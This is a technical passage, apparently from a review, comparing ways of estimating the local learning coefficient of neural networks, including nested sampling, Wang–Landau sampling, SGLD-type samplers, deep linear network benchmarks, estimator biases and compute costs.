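A Metropolis test corrects for the drift and rejects any move that ends above the threshold. A poorly trained network therefore slows the sampling but does not change its long-run distribution, although a finite number of moves can still leave an error. The method uses loss values but not their gradients.

They tested it on Lennard-Jones clusters, groups of particles that attract each other at a distance and repel at close range. The largest had 55 particles, or 165 coordinates. A run with 2,048 live points, replaced 1,024 at a time, took 80 million energy evaluations and 5.4 hours on one GPU. Over five runs, log Z at β = 1 was 233.9 ± 0.8. A conventional nested sampler with the same number of live points used 482 million evaluations and gave 230.7 ± 11.6. The conventional sampler finished in under three minutes because these energies are quick to compute. However,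 doubling its live points moved the average to 243.0, so it had not converged.

As a separate check, thermodynamic integration gave a change in log Z of 148.8 ± 0.4 between β = 0.6 and β = 1, while one run of the new sampler gave 147.5 ± 0.4. The gap is about twice the combined standard error, but the integration used only three temperatures, so discretization error could account for part of it.

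The same run gave β² times the variance of the energy over a range of temperatures. This is the variance estimator, which physicists call the configurational heat capacity. For 55 particles it peaks at about 149 near β = 0.875, which Yallup and Handley attribute to the cluster forming. At low temperatures it should approach 79.5, half the cluster's 159 vibrational directions. An estimate at a single temperature near the peak would be almost twice the coefficient of the minimum, and that estimate alone would not reveal the error. A full curve would show whether the value had levelled off.

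The sampler is attractive for neural networks mainly because it can learn the shape of the low-loss region without a Hessian and still correct for errors in what it learned. Its sixfold reduction in evaluations would also matter more where each evaluation is a pass over a dataset. But the velocity model would have to output a direction in the space of all the network's parameters. The cluster experiment had 12 live points per coordinate, and the model's architecture already had symmetry under rotations and exchanges of particles built in. With a million parameters, 2,048 live points would span only a tiny part of the space.

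The number of moves per replacement is another obstacle. Yallup and Handley set it equal to the number of dimensions, but halving it for a 13-particle cluster had only a small effect on accuracy, so fewer moves may be enough. They still name scaling to larger systems and to energies that take more compute to evaluate as the main open challenges.

### Wang–Landau sampling

Nested sampling lowers a threshold and never goes back up. Wang–Landau sampling, which Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced in 2001, walks up and down through all the loss levels and learns the volume g(E) at each level E as it goes. It starts with g = 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

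1. Propose a change to the parameters, which moves the loss from level E to E'.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, g(E)/g(E')).
3. Multiply g at the current level by a factor f > 1, and add one to a count of visits there.
4. When the counts are roughly equal across levels, reset them and replace f by √f.

The acceptance rule favours levels with small estimated volume, and step 3 makes the walk less likely to stay at levels it has already visited. If g were exact, the walk would visit all levels equally often. The run stops when f is very close to 1. The result is the density of states up to a constant factor, and for continuous parameters the slope of log V against log ε again gives λ. Unlike nested sampling, the method requires the user to divide a continuous loss into bins.

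Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (*Density of states in neural networks*, 2024) applied it to networks in which each weight is +1 or −1. They used single-layer networks with 100 or 784 inputs and networks with one hidden layer, and took the number of misclassified examples as the loss. Since N weights have exactly 2^N settings, they could fix the unknown constant and obtain absolute counts.

On random inputs labelled by another network, the density of states was a bell curve centred on 50% error. On images of the digits 0 and 1, it fell almost linearly on either side of the centre, and unequal numbers of the two digits split the peak in two. When the data were two artificial clusters of points far apart in opposite directions, most weight settings classified nearly everything correctly or nearly everything wrongly, and mislabelling some points moved the peaks back towards the centre. These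 results cover the whole range of errors, but they don't give a learning coefficient, because a finite set of weight settings has no volume that shrinks as a power of ε.

Zhang (2022) had already used the method on continuous weights in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units and learned from 40 points to separate two spiral arms. The largest had 258 parameters, and each pair of training and test sets took 32 billion trial moves. At a training loss of 0.006, networks sampled in proportion to volume had an average test accuracy of 87%, compared with 78% for networks trained with Adam.

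Moving to larger networks required gradients. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached about a million parameters by combining Wang–Landau sampling with molecular dynamics, which uses the loss gradient as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does. At low training loss, the networks that occupied the most volume generally performed better than conventionally trained ones, especially among narrow networks. They plot log volume against log training loss, so where the minimum loss is zero and the volume law holds, the slope at low loss would be the global learning coefficient, which the paper doesn't report.

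*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) extends this comparison to robustness. On modular arithmetic, networks sampled from high-volume regions kept about 95% test accuracy after memorizing noisy new data, while those trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, returned to binary weights, using networks with 76,000 to 152,000 of them. They measured volume as a joint function of training and test accuracy, running several walks that covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged configurations. For their base network on handwritten digits with 30 training images, the most common test accuracy among weight settings with no training errors was 28.5%, compared with 58.7% after gradient training. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The advantage of gradient training generally shrank as the training set grew.

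The larger runs took 274 to 645 hours, even with six levels of training accuracy and at most 600 images. Each walk took 412 to 969 million steps, and each step required a pass over the full training and test sets.

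## Which minibatch sampler recovers known coefficients

No theorem shows which minibatch sampler is best near a degenerate minimum, so the choice depends on tests where the coefficient is known. The largest such test is the benchmark in *From Global to Local*, which runs five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about a hundred million parameters. The samplers are plain SGLD, two preconditioned samplers that rescale the steps for each parameter (RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD), and two that use momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). The first version of the paper, from 2025, recommended RMSProp-SGLD, which is still among the best for large networks in the revised version. But the revision adds a second kind of test point, where the two preconditioned samplers are biased and the momentum samplers do well.

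### Exact coefficients for deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so its output depends only on their product. Many sets of matrices have the same product, which makes the minima degenerate. Aoyagi (2024), in *Consideration on the learning efficiency of multiple-layered neural networks with linear units*, gives the global learning coefficient in closed form. For M layers of equal width H and a target matrix of rank r, the formula simplifies to

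λ = rH − r²/2 + (M + 1)Δ²/(4M) + a(M − a)/(4M),

where Δ = H − r and a is the remainder after dividing Δ by M.

For example, three layers of width 4 have 48 parameters. If the target has rank 2, then Δ = 2 and a = 2, so λ = 8 − 2 + 16/12 + 2/12 = 7.5. A regular model with 48 parameters would have λ = 24.

The value 7.5 applies only to the most degenerate solutions. If the first two layers are invertible and only the third has rank 2, changing the third layer alone can produce any small change in the 16 entries of the product. The loss then rises quadratically in 16 directions and is flat in the other 32, so the LLC is 8. The difference is much larger in wide networks. For ten layers of width 500 and a target of zero, the formula gives 68,750, but the LLC is 125,000 at a solution where nine layers are invertible and the tenth is zero.

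*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) supplies the mathematics for the less degenerate solutions. The solution set consists of several pieces, and the LLC at a solution is half the number of independent conditions that define the largest piece through it. In the small example, 16 conditions define the piece through the solution with two invertible layers, so the LLC there is 8. The most degenerate solutions also lie on a piece defined by only 15 conditions, so their LLC is 7.5.

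The ranks of all products of consecutive layers determine which pieces pass through a given solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland find the pieces by solving a series of integer optimization problems. The number of problems grows so quickly with depth and width that they can do this only for small networks.

### The test points

Hitchcock and Hoogland call the most degenerate solutions special points. To build one, they give every layer the same r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with r at most half the width. They then insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring layers, which hides the pattern but leaves the LLC unchanged. For a generic point, which is usually less degenerate, they draw each layer's rank separately and shuffle its rows and columns, then insert random matrices in the same way.

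The random matrices change a vector's length only by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65, to keep the arithmetic stable. The layers therefore have similar scales. Preconditioning is meant to correct mismatched scales, so the benchmark may understate its benefit for trained networks.

The first version did not make this distinction between points. It reduced the rank of each layer independently with probability one half and took Aoyagi's formula as the true LLC. That formula gives the lowest coefficient anywhere in the solution set, and the LLC at a point generated this way can be almost twice as high. A sampler that underestimated the LLC could therefore have appeared unbiased. Lau and colleagues had generated their deep linear networks by the same procedure, so the same caution applies to their reported accuracy. The revised version avoids the problem by using special points where the formula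 is correct.

Each run is a single chain of 50,000 steps that starts at the anchor and averages the loss over the last 5,000. The dataset has a million examples, the batch size is 500, γ is 1 and β is 1/log n. Hitchcock and Hoogland test 100 networks of each size. They define the relative error as (λ − estimate)/λ, so a positive value means an underestimate (the first version of the paper used the opposite sign). They also report the share of runs that fail numerically, the spread of the errors across networks, and the order preservation rate, the share of network pairs that the estimates rank correctly.

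The estimator printed in the first version is seriously flawed because it subtracts the anchor's loss on a single minibatch. In a network with 100 outputs and the stated label noise, that loss has a standard error of about 0.16. Multiplying by nβ raises the error to 11,000, while a typical coefficient for five layers of width 100 is only about 4,000. Some samplers gave precise estimates for small networks, so the code probably used a better reference loss than the printed one.

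### Results at special points

The four main classes are named after their approximate parameter counts. In the first version, the smallest class had 2 to 10 layers of width 50 to 500, and the largest had 2 to 40 layers of width 500 to 3,000.

| Class | Best samplers at special points | Size of the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100K | RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Less clear than in the larger classes |
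| 1M | RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Clear |
| 10M | RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Clear |
| 100M | RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD | Clear, but smaller than at 10M |

The main advantage of RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD is that they are less sensitive to step size. In the first version, every sampler had some step size at which its average relative error was close to zero, but these two stayed accurate over a wider range, and their errors varied less between networks for a given average error. In the largest class, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs failed at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, so that average covered only the runs that didn't fail.

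A rough calculation suggests why SGLD performs poorly at special points. For a network with 20 layers of width 500 and a target of rank 125, the formula gives λ = 91,602.5. In suitable coordinates, every layer contains a 375-by-375 block of zeros, and these blocks account for about 40% of λ. They affect the output only through their product, so the loss stays almost flat until all 20 have grown.

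If SGLD runs for 50,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, a weight with zero gradient moves about 0.03, and the blocks add about 3 to the estimate instead of 37,000. Doubling the step size would move the chain far enough for the blocks to add substantially to the estimate. But the steepest direction becomes unstable at about that doubled step size, η = 4 × 10⁻⁸, even with full-data gradients, and minibatch noise lowers the limit further.

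So no single step size suits both the zero blocks and the steep directions in a chain of this length. This fits the revised version's results for small networks, where SGLD underestimates the LLC at special points and larger steps mostly cause more runs to fail. RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD set a separate step size for each parameter, so they can explore the zero blocks without becoming unstable elsewhere.

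The calculation also shows how an average error of zero can mislead. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁸, full-data SGLD nearly doubles the contribution of the steepest directions but misses that of the blocks, so the estimate is about 31% too low. Minibatch noise raises the estimate further, and at some step size the errors cancel and the total is correct.

RMSProp-SGLD and AdamSGLD also preserve the order of the coefficients over a wider range of step sizes, though this advantage is less evident in the smallest class. As the step size increases, estimates become well ordered before they become accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider order important because many applications only track how the LLC changes during training. But λ grows roughly as the square of the width, so coefficients within one class can differ by a factor of 100. Two checkpoints of the same network usually have much closer coefficients,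 so a sampler that ranks the benchmark's networks correctly could still misorder the checkpoints.

### Generic points in small networks

The comparison with generic points uses smaller networks because their exact coefficients are slow to compute. For each sampler, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose the step size with the best average accuracy. They tuned it separately for the two kinds of point, but the best value differed only for SGHMC.

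| Sampler | Special points | Generic points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGLD | Underestimates, with a large spread | About as good as SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSProp-SGLD | At most mild overestimation | Systematic overestimation, smaller spread |
| AdamSGLD | At most mild overestimation | Systematic overestimation, smaller spread |
| SGHMC | Accurate | Similar accuracy, smaller spread |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, smaller spread |

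SGHMC and SGNHT appear best at both kinds of point. SGLD improves at generic points because, when some layers have high rank, more of the coefficient comes from ordinary quadratic directions, which a short chain can explore.

The missing drift correction could still explain why the two preconditioned samplers overestimate the coefficients, because its effect persists at small steps. Too large a step would also inflate the estimates, but tuning should have found a smaller one unless the grid of step sizes was too coarse. The same upward bias might exist at special points, where unexplored zero blocks would partly hide it.

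Special points are a negligible fraction of the solution set, so training is unlikely to end exactly at one, although it may come close if it favours low-rank weights. The case most relevant to practice is therefore probably a large network at a generic point, which nobody has tested. RMSProp-SGLD has the best evidence for large, highly degenerate models, but SGHMC or SGNHT is a better choice for small ones, so these results don't show that one sampler is best overall.

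### Choosing a step size without the answer

Tuning on the benchmark uses the true coefficient, which is unavailable for an ordinary network. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore prefer RMSProp-SGLD to AdamSGLD because it is easier to tell when its step size is too large, although the two are about equally accurate. RMSProp-SGLD fails abruptly above a certain step size. Its loss trace shows large spikes, and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces show no obvious sign that the step is too large. With RMSProp-SGLD, a user can find an upper limit by increasing the step size until the sampler fails, and then reduce it.

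A step just below that limit may still give an inaccurate estimate, and a step that is too small causes no visible failure. Comparing the estimate with d/2 is also a weak check for degenerate models. The 20-layer example has five million parameters, so an estimate could be 27 times too high and still be below d/2.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They trained it for 75,000 steps on text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Each layer has eight attention heads, separate units that move information between positions in the text. To estimate the LLC of one head at a time, they sampled that head's weights and froze the rest. They report results for the second head in the third layer.

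They repeated the estimates at several training checkpoints with step sizes of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³. The RMSProp-SGLD curves changed less with the step size than the SGLD curves did, and the RMSProp-SGLD loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned invalid numbers, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate.

The true coefficient of this head is unknown, so the test uses stability as a proxy for accuracy. The proxy is imperfect because an error that doesn't depend on the step size would leave the curves just as consistent. The four step sizes also aren't directly comparable between the two samplers, because RMSProp-SGLD divides each one by the recent size of the gradient. SGLD might have been equally stable over a range of smaller steps. The test is therefore evidence that RMSProp-SGLD is easier to tune in a real model, but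 not that its estimates are more accurate.

### Two-parameter models

More exact coefficients became available in 2026 from *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. The paper computes them for small networks that raise each hidden value to a fixed power. Every layer uses the same 2-by-2 weight matrix, whose entries depend on two parameters, θ1 and θ2. The target is the zero function, and the anchor is the origin. For L layers and power s, every coefficient computed so far agrees with

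λ = 3(s − 1)/(4(s^L − 1)).

The paper compares these values with SGLD estimates from five chains of 10,000 steps, using η = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1 throughout. Each cell gives the exact coefficient followed by the estimate. A dash means the exact computation took more than an hour and SGLD failed numerically.

| Layers | Power 2 | Power 3 | Power 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.750 / 0.677 | 0.750 / 0.677 | 0.750 / 0.677 |
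| 2 | 0.250 / 0.154 | 0.188 / 0.081 | 0.150 / 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.107 / 0.038 | 0.058 / 0.025 | 0.036 / 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.050 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.007 | – |
| 5 | 0.024 / 0.006 | – | – |

SGLD underestimates every coefficient, by 9.7% to 75.2%, and the error tends to grow with depth. This agrees with its behaviour at the benchmark's special points. The chains were probably too short, because a parameter that the loss doesn't constrain moves only about 0.32 in 10,000 steps of this size, while the pull towards the anchor alone would let it reach a typical distance of 1.

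The pull may also explain part of the error. With five layers and power 2, the loss rises as the 62nd power of the distance from the origin in most directions, so the low-loss region extends far enough for the pull to matter. For the one-parameter loss w⁶², with nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 1, even a perfect sampler would give a mean-loss estimate 22% too low. A weaker pull would reduce this error.

The estimates are much better at ranking the models. The table contains ten distinct networks, since the power makes no difference with one layer. SGLD orders 42 of the 45 pairs correctly (93%). The three mistakes all involve networks with neighbouring coefficients, such as the two-layer networks with powers 3 and 4. Estimates can therefore be wrong by a factor of four and still have a high order preservation rate.

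This experiment can't show which sampler is best, because it tests only plain SGLD at one fixed setting. The same setup would be an easy way to compare all five samplers. The exact algorithm takes a fraction of a second for many of the shallow networks and, unlike Aoyagi's formula, doesn't require a special choice of solution.

### Estimates for one block or one unit

*Measuring Dead Directions* also tests plain SGLD on parts of a network. The small network with a tuned estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 was a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. Sampling only one of its MLP blocks (a block of hidden units) and freezing everything else gave an estimate of 147 ± 2, and the chains again agreed closely.

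The two values are hard to reconcile. If the loss is quadratic near the anchor, freezing some of the weights can't increase the coefficient or, with β and γ unchanged, the exact mean-loss value. The higher estimate for the block therefore suggests that the settings differed, that at least one chain had not explored enough, or that the loss is far from quadratic near the anchor. Agreement between chains doesn't distinguish these possibilities.

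The estimate for a single dead unit was negative, and no setting tried during tuning gave a usable value. The paper's separate geometric method gives the unit's dead direction a coefficient of 1/6. A value this small is hard to measure by sampling because noise in the minibatch loss comes from the whole network and doesn't shrink when most of the weights are frozen.

Another network happens to have a block with a known coefficient. Training with a variant of Adam had shrunk the inputs to one MLP block to a scale of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so changing the block's weights had almost no effect on the output. Its coefficient should be close to zero, and the median SGLD estimate over three training runs was 0.4. With six other optimizers, the medians for the same block were between 17 and 756. This is an easy test, however, because even a chain that explores badly will give an estimate near zero if the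 weights don't affect the loss.

SGLD settings that worked for one network often failed for another, even when the architecture and the task were the same. The paper compares 18 checkpoints that share an architecture and a task, and tunes SGLD separately for each, with three step sizes and two values of γ. Only 11 gave a positive estimate from chains that agreed with one another. Four of the seven failures were checkpoints trained with the Muon optimizer and no weight decay, so leaving out the failures could bias a comparison between training methods.

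## Whether the methods measure the same number

When two samplers give different values for a deep linear network, at least one is wrong, because the exact coefficient is available. For a trained transformer, however, two estimators can differ without either being wrong, because the LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance and every method works at a finite temperature or tolerance. Even with perfect sampling, each method returns a quantity that equals the LLC only in that limit.

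### Which directions the estimate counts

Suppose that the loss is quadratic around the anchor, with curvatures h_i, and define

r_i = nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

The pull towards the anchor lowers direction i's share of the mean-loss estimate from 1/2 to r_i/2. Its share of the variance estimate is r_i²/2. Adding up the directions gives

mean-loss estimate = Σ r_i/2

variance estimate = Σ r_i²/2,

which Cai derives in matrix form. The LLC is 1/2 for every direction with positive curvature, however small. The estimates approach that value only for directions much steeper than γ/(nβ), where r_i is close to 1. A direction at exactly this threshold has r_i = 1/2, so it counts 0.25 in the mean-loss estimate and 0.125 in the variance estimate. Much flatter directions count almost nothing individually, but a network can have a great many of them. For example, 100,000 directions with r_i = 0.01 add 500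 to the mean-loss estimate and only 5 to the variance estimate.

The gap between the two estimators is informative, and not only for quadratic losses. As nβ rises with γ fixed, the average loss falls at a rate equal to its variance. It follows from the product rule that

d(mean-loss estimate)/d log(nβ) = mean-loss estimate − variance estimate.

If the two estimates agree, the mean-loss estimate has levelled off with respect to temperature, at least locally, and if they differ, it would change at a different temperature. In the quadratic case the gap is Σ r_i(1 − r_i)/2, so it comes from directions of intermediate curvature.

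For example, take 1,000 directions with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 100, and let nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100. The threshold is 0.01, and half the directions have curvatures above it. The LLC is 500, the mean-loss estimate is 250 and the variance estimate is 223. Raising nβ tenfold would raise the mean-loss estimate to about 312. The estimates have no plateau in this range, so no temperature within it gives the LLC.

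Cai's MNIST networks show a gap of this kind at epoch 100, when the mean-loss estimate was 373 and the noise-corrected variance estimate was 228. If the chains sampled accurately, doubling nβ would raise the mean-loss estimate by roughly 100. Each quadratic direction adds at most 1/8 to the gap, so a gap of 145 requires at least 1,160 partly counted directions. A chain that hasn't finished exploring can produce a similar gap. This explanation is less likely because Cai's chains moved about as far as the pull allows, but total distance doesn't show whether every direction had relaxed.

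### The logarithm at a crossing

Multiplicity causes a different error, which doesn't depend on a pull. For K = w1²w2² on the square [−1, 1]², the volume is V(ε) = 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so the local slope of log V against log ε is 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)). The true λ is 0.5, but the slope is about 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and reaches 0.49 only at ε ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴³.

The logarithm affects every method that measures the true volume or samples the true posterior. The values below assume perfect sampling with a flat prior on the square.

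| Method | Estimate of λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Volume slope at ε = 10⁻⁶, as in nested sampling | 0.437 |
| Mean-loss estimator at nβ = 10⁶ | 0.437 |
| Variance estimator at nβ = 10⁶ | 0.433 |
| Slope of the free energy from nβ = 10⁵ to 10⁷ | 0.436 |
| Mean-loss estimates at nβ = 10⁵ and 10⁶, extrapolated in 1/log(nβ) | 0.491 |
| Finite set of random rays from the crossing | 0.500 |

The extrapolation is the regression that Cullen and colleagues use. The rays give the right answer only because they miss the arms of the cross, which contain the extra volume that produces the logarithm. The absolute free energy is also unaffected, because the error arises only when one reads an exponent from it.

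The first four rows show a limitation of the gap test. The mean-loss and variance estimates differ by only 0.004, but both are more than 0.06 too low. An estimate can be almost level and still be some way from its limiting value.

With a Gaussian pull, the size of the error also depends on γ. Cai's exact formula for an anchor at the crossing shows that the correction depends on log(nβ/γ²) rather than log(nβ) alone. At nβ = 10⁴, the mean-loss value is 0.41 for γ = 1 and 0.18 for γ = 100.

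This error is probably minor in wide networks. Aoyagi's results for deep linear networks give a multiplicity of 3 at the most degenerate solutions of the three-layer network with λ = 7.5. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, the leading correction is 2/11.2, or about 2% of λ. For the 20-layer network with λ = 91,602.5, the multiplicity is 76 and the correction is roughly 7. Uncounted shallow directions can cause much larger errors.

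### The region a chain explores

The theory defines the LLC on a bounded neighbourhood of the anchor, but a Gaussian pull gives every parameter some probability. Barajas-Solano therefore describes the result as an approximation that depends on γ.

For K = w1²w2⁴ with the anchor at (0, 1), the LLC is 1/2 at the anchor but 1/4 on the line w2 = 0. At nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the exact mean-loss value is 0.497. At γ = 1 it is 0.243, which is close to the LLC on the line w2 = 0 rather than at the anchor. For any fixed γ, the value tends to 1/4 as nβ grows, because the extra volume near w2 = 0 eventually outweighs the Gaussian penalty. At γ = 100 this would require nβ of around 10⁸⁴, so it has no practical effect.

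Larsson describes how Langevin dynamics gets there. When nβ is large, w1 fluctuates quickly and its average effect on w2 is a force. For K = w1^(2k1) w2^(2k2), a chain on the line w1 = 0 moves according to

dw2 ≈ −(k2/k1)(1/w2) dt + √2 dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of the injected noise. Here k1 = 1 and k2 = 2, so the drift is −2/w2, and once the chain reaches the more degenerate line, it stays there. When k1 = k2, it stops at the crossing, where λ is unchanged but the multiplicity is 2. A quadratic pull adds its own drift but doesn't remove the singular one. Larsson's derivation of this equation is heuristic.

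However, the equation implies that without a pull, the chain takes an average of 1/η steps to drift from w2 = 1 to the degenerate line, or 100,000 steps at η = 10⁻⁵. A chain of 10,000 steps would usually stay near the anchor and give an estimate of about 0.5. So at γ = 1, a short SGLD chain comes closer to the LLC than a perfect sampler does. A Metropolis correction or replica exchange would sample the target distribution more accurately but move the estimate further from the coefficient at the anchor.

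This may partly explain why local sampling works better than existing theory predicts. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland call a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice, a central issue in explaining that success. They acknowledge that the theorem justifying the estimator does not cover their experiments, because they use a Gaussian prior.

For large models, the number of steps can restrict this region more than γ does. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* estimates LLCs for the language model Pythia-6.9B using nβ = 30, γ = 300, η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ and chains of 100 steps. In a long enough chain, a direction with a curvature of γ/(nβ) = 10 would count 0.25. But under the standard SGLD update, a weight that doesn't affect the loss reaches only about 9% of its long-run variance in 100 steps, and even at the last step a direction needs a curvature of about 80 to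 count 0.25. A longer chain with the same settings would therefore give a larger estimate.

### Different losses and measures

Methods can also differ in the function whose low values define the neighbourhood. Most use the training loss, while Scherlis and Belrose use the KL divergence from the anchor's outputs. If the anchor reproduces the true distribution, the excess population loss equals this divergence, so both have the same exponent. Otherwise, their exponents can differ even in the limit.

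For example, a linear regression with ten weights and four training examples has a training loss that rises in only four directions, so λ = 2. The divergence from the fitted model's predictions on a thousand new inputs rises in all ten directions, so λ = 5. The two exponents describe how many ways there are to fit the training data and to keep the same behaviour on new data, respectively. The difference comes from the choice of inputs, since the divergence on the four training inputs would also give λ = 2.

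Elliott and colleagues point out that one can compare models trained with different settings by estimating all their LLCs with the same loss function. But the usual interpretation of these estimates requires each model to be near a local minimum of that function, and training on a different objective doesn't ensure this.

Replacing a flat measure with a Gaussian one leaves the exponent unchanged but can lower the slope at a finite tolerance. When the low-loss region is much wider than the Gaussian in some direction, tightening the tolerance removes almost no probability along that direction, so it adds almost nothing to the slope. One version of Scherlis and Belrose's paper suggests the Gaussian measure as a possible reason for their slope of d/2, but that would require the Gaussian to raise the slope, not lower it.

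Comparing a volume slope with a posterior average also requires matching their scales. The average excess loss at inverse temperature β is about λ/(nβ), so when λ is large, that is the matching tolerance for the volume slope. With λ = 100 and nβ = 10⁴, the tolerance is 0.01, a hundred times larger than 1/(nβ). At matched scales and with the same measure, the slope of log V approximately equals the mean-loss estimate, so nested sampling is a fair check on SGLD even when neither is near the limit.

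### The exponent or a finite-scale number

The argument for insisting on the exponent is that the theory is about the exponent. It doesn't depend on γ or on how one scales the parameters, and it determines how the free energy grows with the amount of data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* adds a result about data compression. When the model can represent the true distribution, and under some technical conditions, there is a code that first describes a parameter setting and then the data, with an excess length of

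λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term.

The excess code length is relative to a code based on the true distribution. The proof describes parameters to a tolerance proportional to 1/n, so the exponent controls the code length as n grows. No comparable theorem covers the number SGLD returns at an arbitrary nβ and γ.

But the strict limit can be uninformative about a trained network. For K = (w² − 0.01)² with the anchor at w = 0.1, the curvature at the anchor is positive, so the LLC is 1/2. Without a pull, the mean-loss value is 0.50 at nβ = 10⁶ but 0.22 at nβ = 100, because at that coarser scale the loss is approximately w⁴. Training may often stop near a degenerate point without reaching it, and then only the measurement at lower nβ detects the degeneracy.

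Even a method that measures the exponent directly has to choose a scale. *Measuring Dead Directions* moves a distance t away from the checkpoint along a nearly flat direction and measures the Fisher information, which is the curvature of the divergence between outputs. If the divergence rises as t^(2k), the Fisher information rises as t^(2(k−1)), and the direction's coefficient is 1/(2k). In a transformer block with GELU activations, this gave k = 1.95, where theory predicts 2. The fit excludes the smallest distances, where the curve flattens because the direction is slightly wrong or the checkpoint isn't exactly singular. Combining the coefficients of several directions into one λ also requires knowing whether the directions are independent or cross.

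Computer arithmetic also breaks the power law at the finest scale. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) studies a "learning capacity", the statistical analogue of heat capacity. A parameter that can take only discrete values contributes the usual amount to this capacity at moderate sample sizes, but its contribution falls to zero once there is enough data to distinguish neighbouring values. A network stored at finite precision has discrete parameters, so a useful estimate has to come from a range of scales well above the rounding error.

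Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give the finite-scale number a more specific meaning for language models. They decompose the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns ordered by strength. For a pair of adjacent words, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. They prove that if the model's gradients and log-probabilities barely respond to the weak modes, removing those modes barely changes the SGLD estimate. On this view, raising β increases the resolution, bringing rarer word pairs into the estimate. This could also explain why estimates look reasonable at parameters that don't minimize the population loss, since those parameters might minimize a simplified loss that contains only the patterns the model has learned.

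However, the theorem applies only to a narrow range of settings. It requires nβM < γ, where M bounds how quickly the gradient changes and so bounds every curvature. This is the same as requiring r_i < 1/2 in every direction, so in the quadratic case the guarantee holds only where each direction contributes less than half its true amount. For Chen and Murfet's Pythia-6.9B settings, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, M must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the small image classifier they cite had a largest curvature of 150.

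The finite-scale number has better empirical support. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* measured how coarsely one can round the weights of Pythia models before the loss rises by 0.5. Over much of training, this maximum coarseness was close to a linear function of the estimated LLC, with R² of at least 0.98 after some checkpoints were excluded. Both quantities rise during training, which accounts for part of the correlation. A loss increase of 0.5 is also far from the limit of zero tolerance, so the result supports using the estimate to measure complexity at a coarse scale, but not to measure λ. The paper says that its estimates are meaningful only up to the unknown effect of β.

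Researchers who track one model through training usually argue that a constant error doesn't matter if β and γ stay fixed. Cai's tests partly support this. Reducing γ by a factor of 64 raised the corrected variance estimate at epoch 40 from 65 to 840, so its absolute value meant little on its own. Yet the estimate rose between epochs 40 and 100 in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength. The size of the rise varied from 6% to 27% and depended on the linear part of the loss, so even a consistent trend need not reflect degeneracy.

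Fixed settings can also produce a false trend. If the curvature in 200 directions rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while γ/(nβ) stays at 0.01, their contribution to the mean-loss estimate rises from 9 to 50, even though their contribution to the LLC stays at 100.

The estimates can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one network has 100 directions of curvature 1, and another has 60 of curvature 1 and 200 of curvature 0.001. Their LLCs are 50 and 130. At nβ = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the mean-loss estimates are 49.5 and 38.8, but at γ = 1 they are 50 and 121. Repeating the comparison at a second value of γ or β would reveal such a reversal, whereas running more chains at the original settings would not.

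## What each method costs as data and models grow

Repeating an estimate at a second temperature or localization strength doubles the compute required, and most of the more exact methods multiply it by far more. One can compare the methods by counting single-example evaluations of the loss or its gradient. A gradient takes about three times as much arithmetic as the loss alone. In a language model, each example is a sequence of text, so the compute per evaluation also grows with the number of tokens.

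### One budget for every method

Let n be the number of training examples, m the batch size, T the number of steps (leapfrog steps for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo), J the number of temperatures and k the number of random directions. The table uses the settings of the deep linear benchmark, which are 50,000 steps, batches of 500 and a million examples.

| Method | Formula | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
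| Minibatch sampler | Tm | 25 million gradients |
| Minibatch sampler, 20 temperatures | JTm | 500 million gradients |
| Full-data sampler | Tn | 50 billion gradients |
| Full-data sampler, 20 temperatures | JTn | 1 trillion gradients |
| 100 random directions, 25 search steps each, 1,024 examples | k × search steps × examples | 2.6 million losses |
| Nested sampling, one tenfold drop in excess loss at λ = 100 | replacements × moves × n | 2.3 trillion losses |

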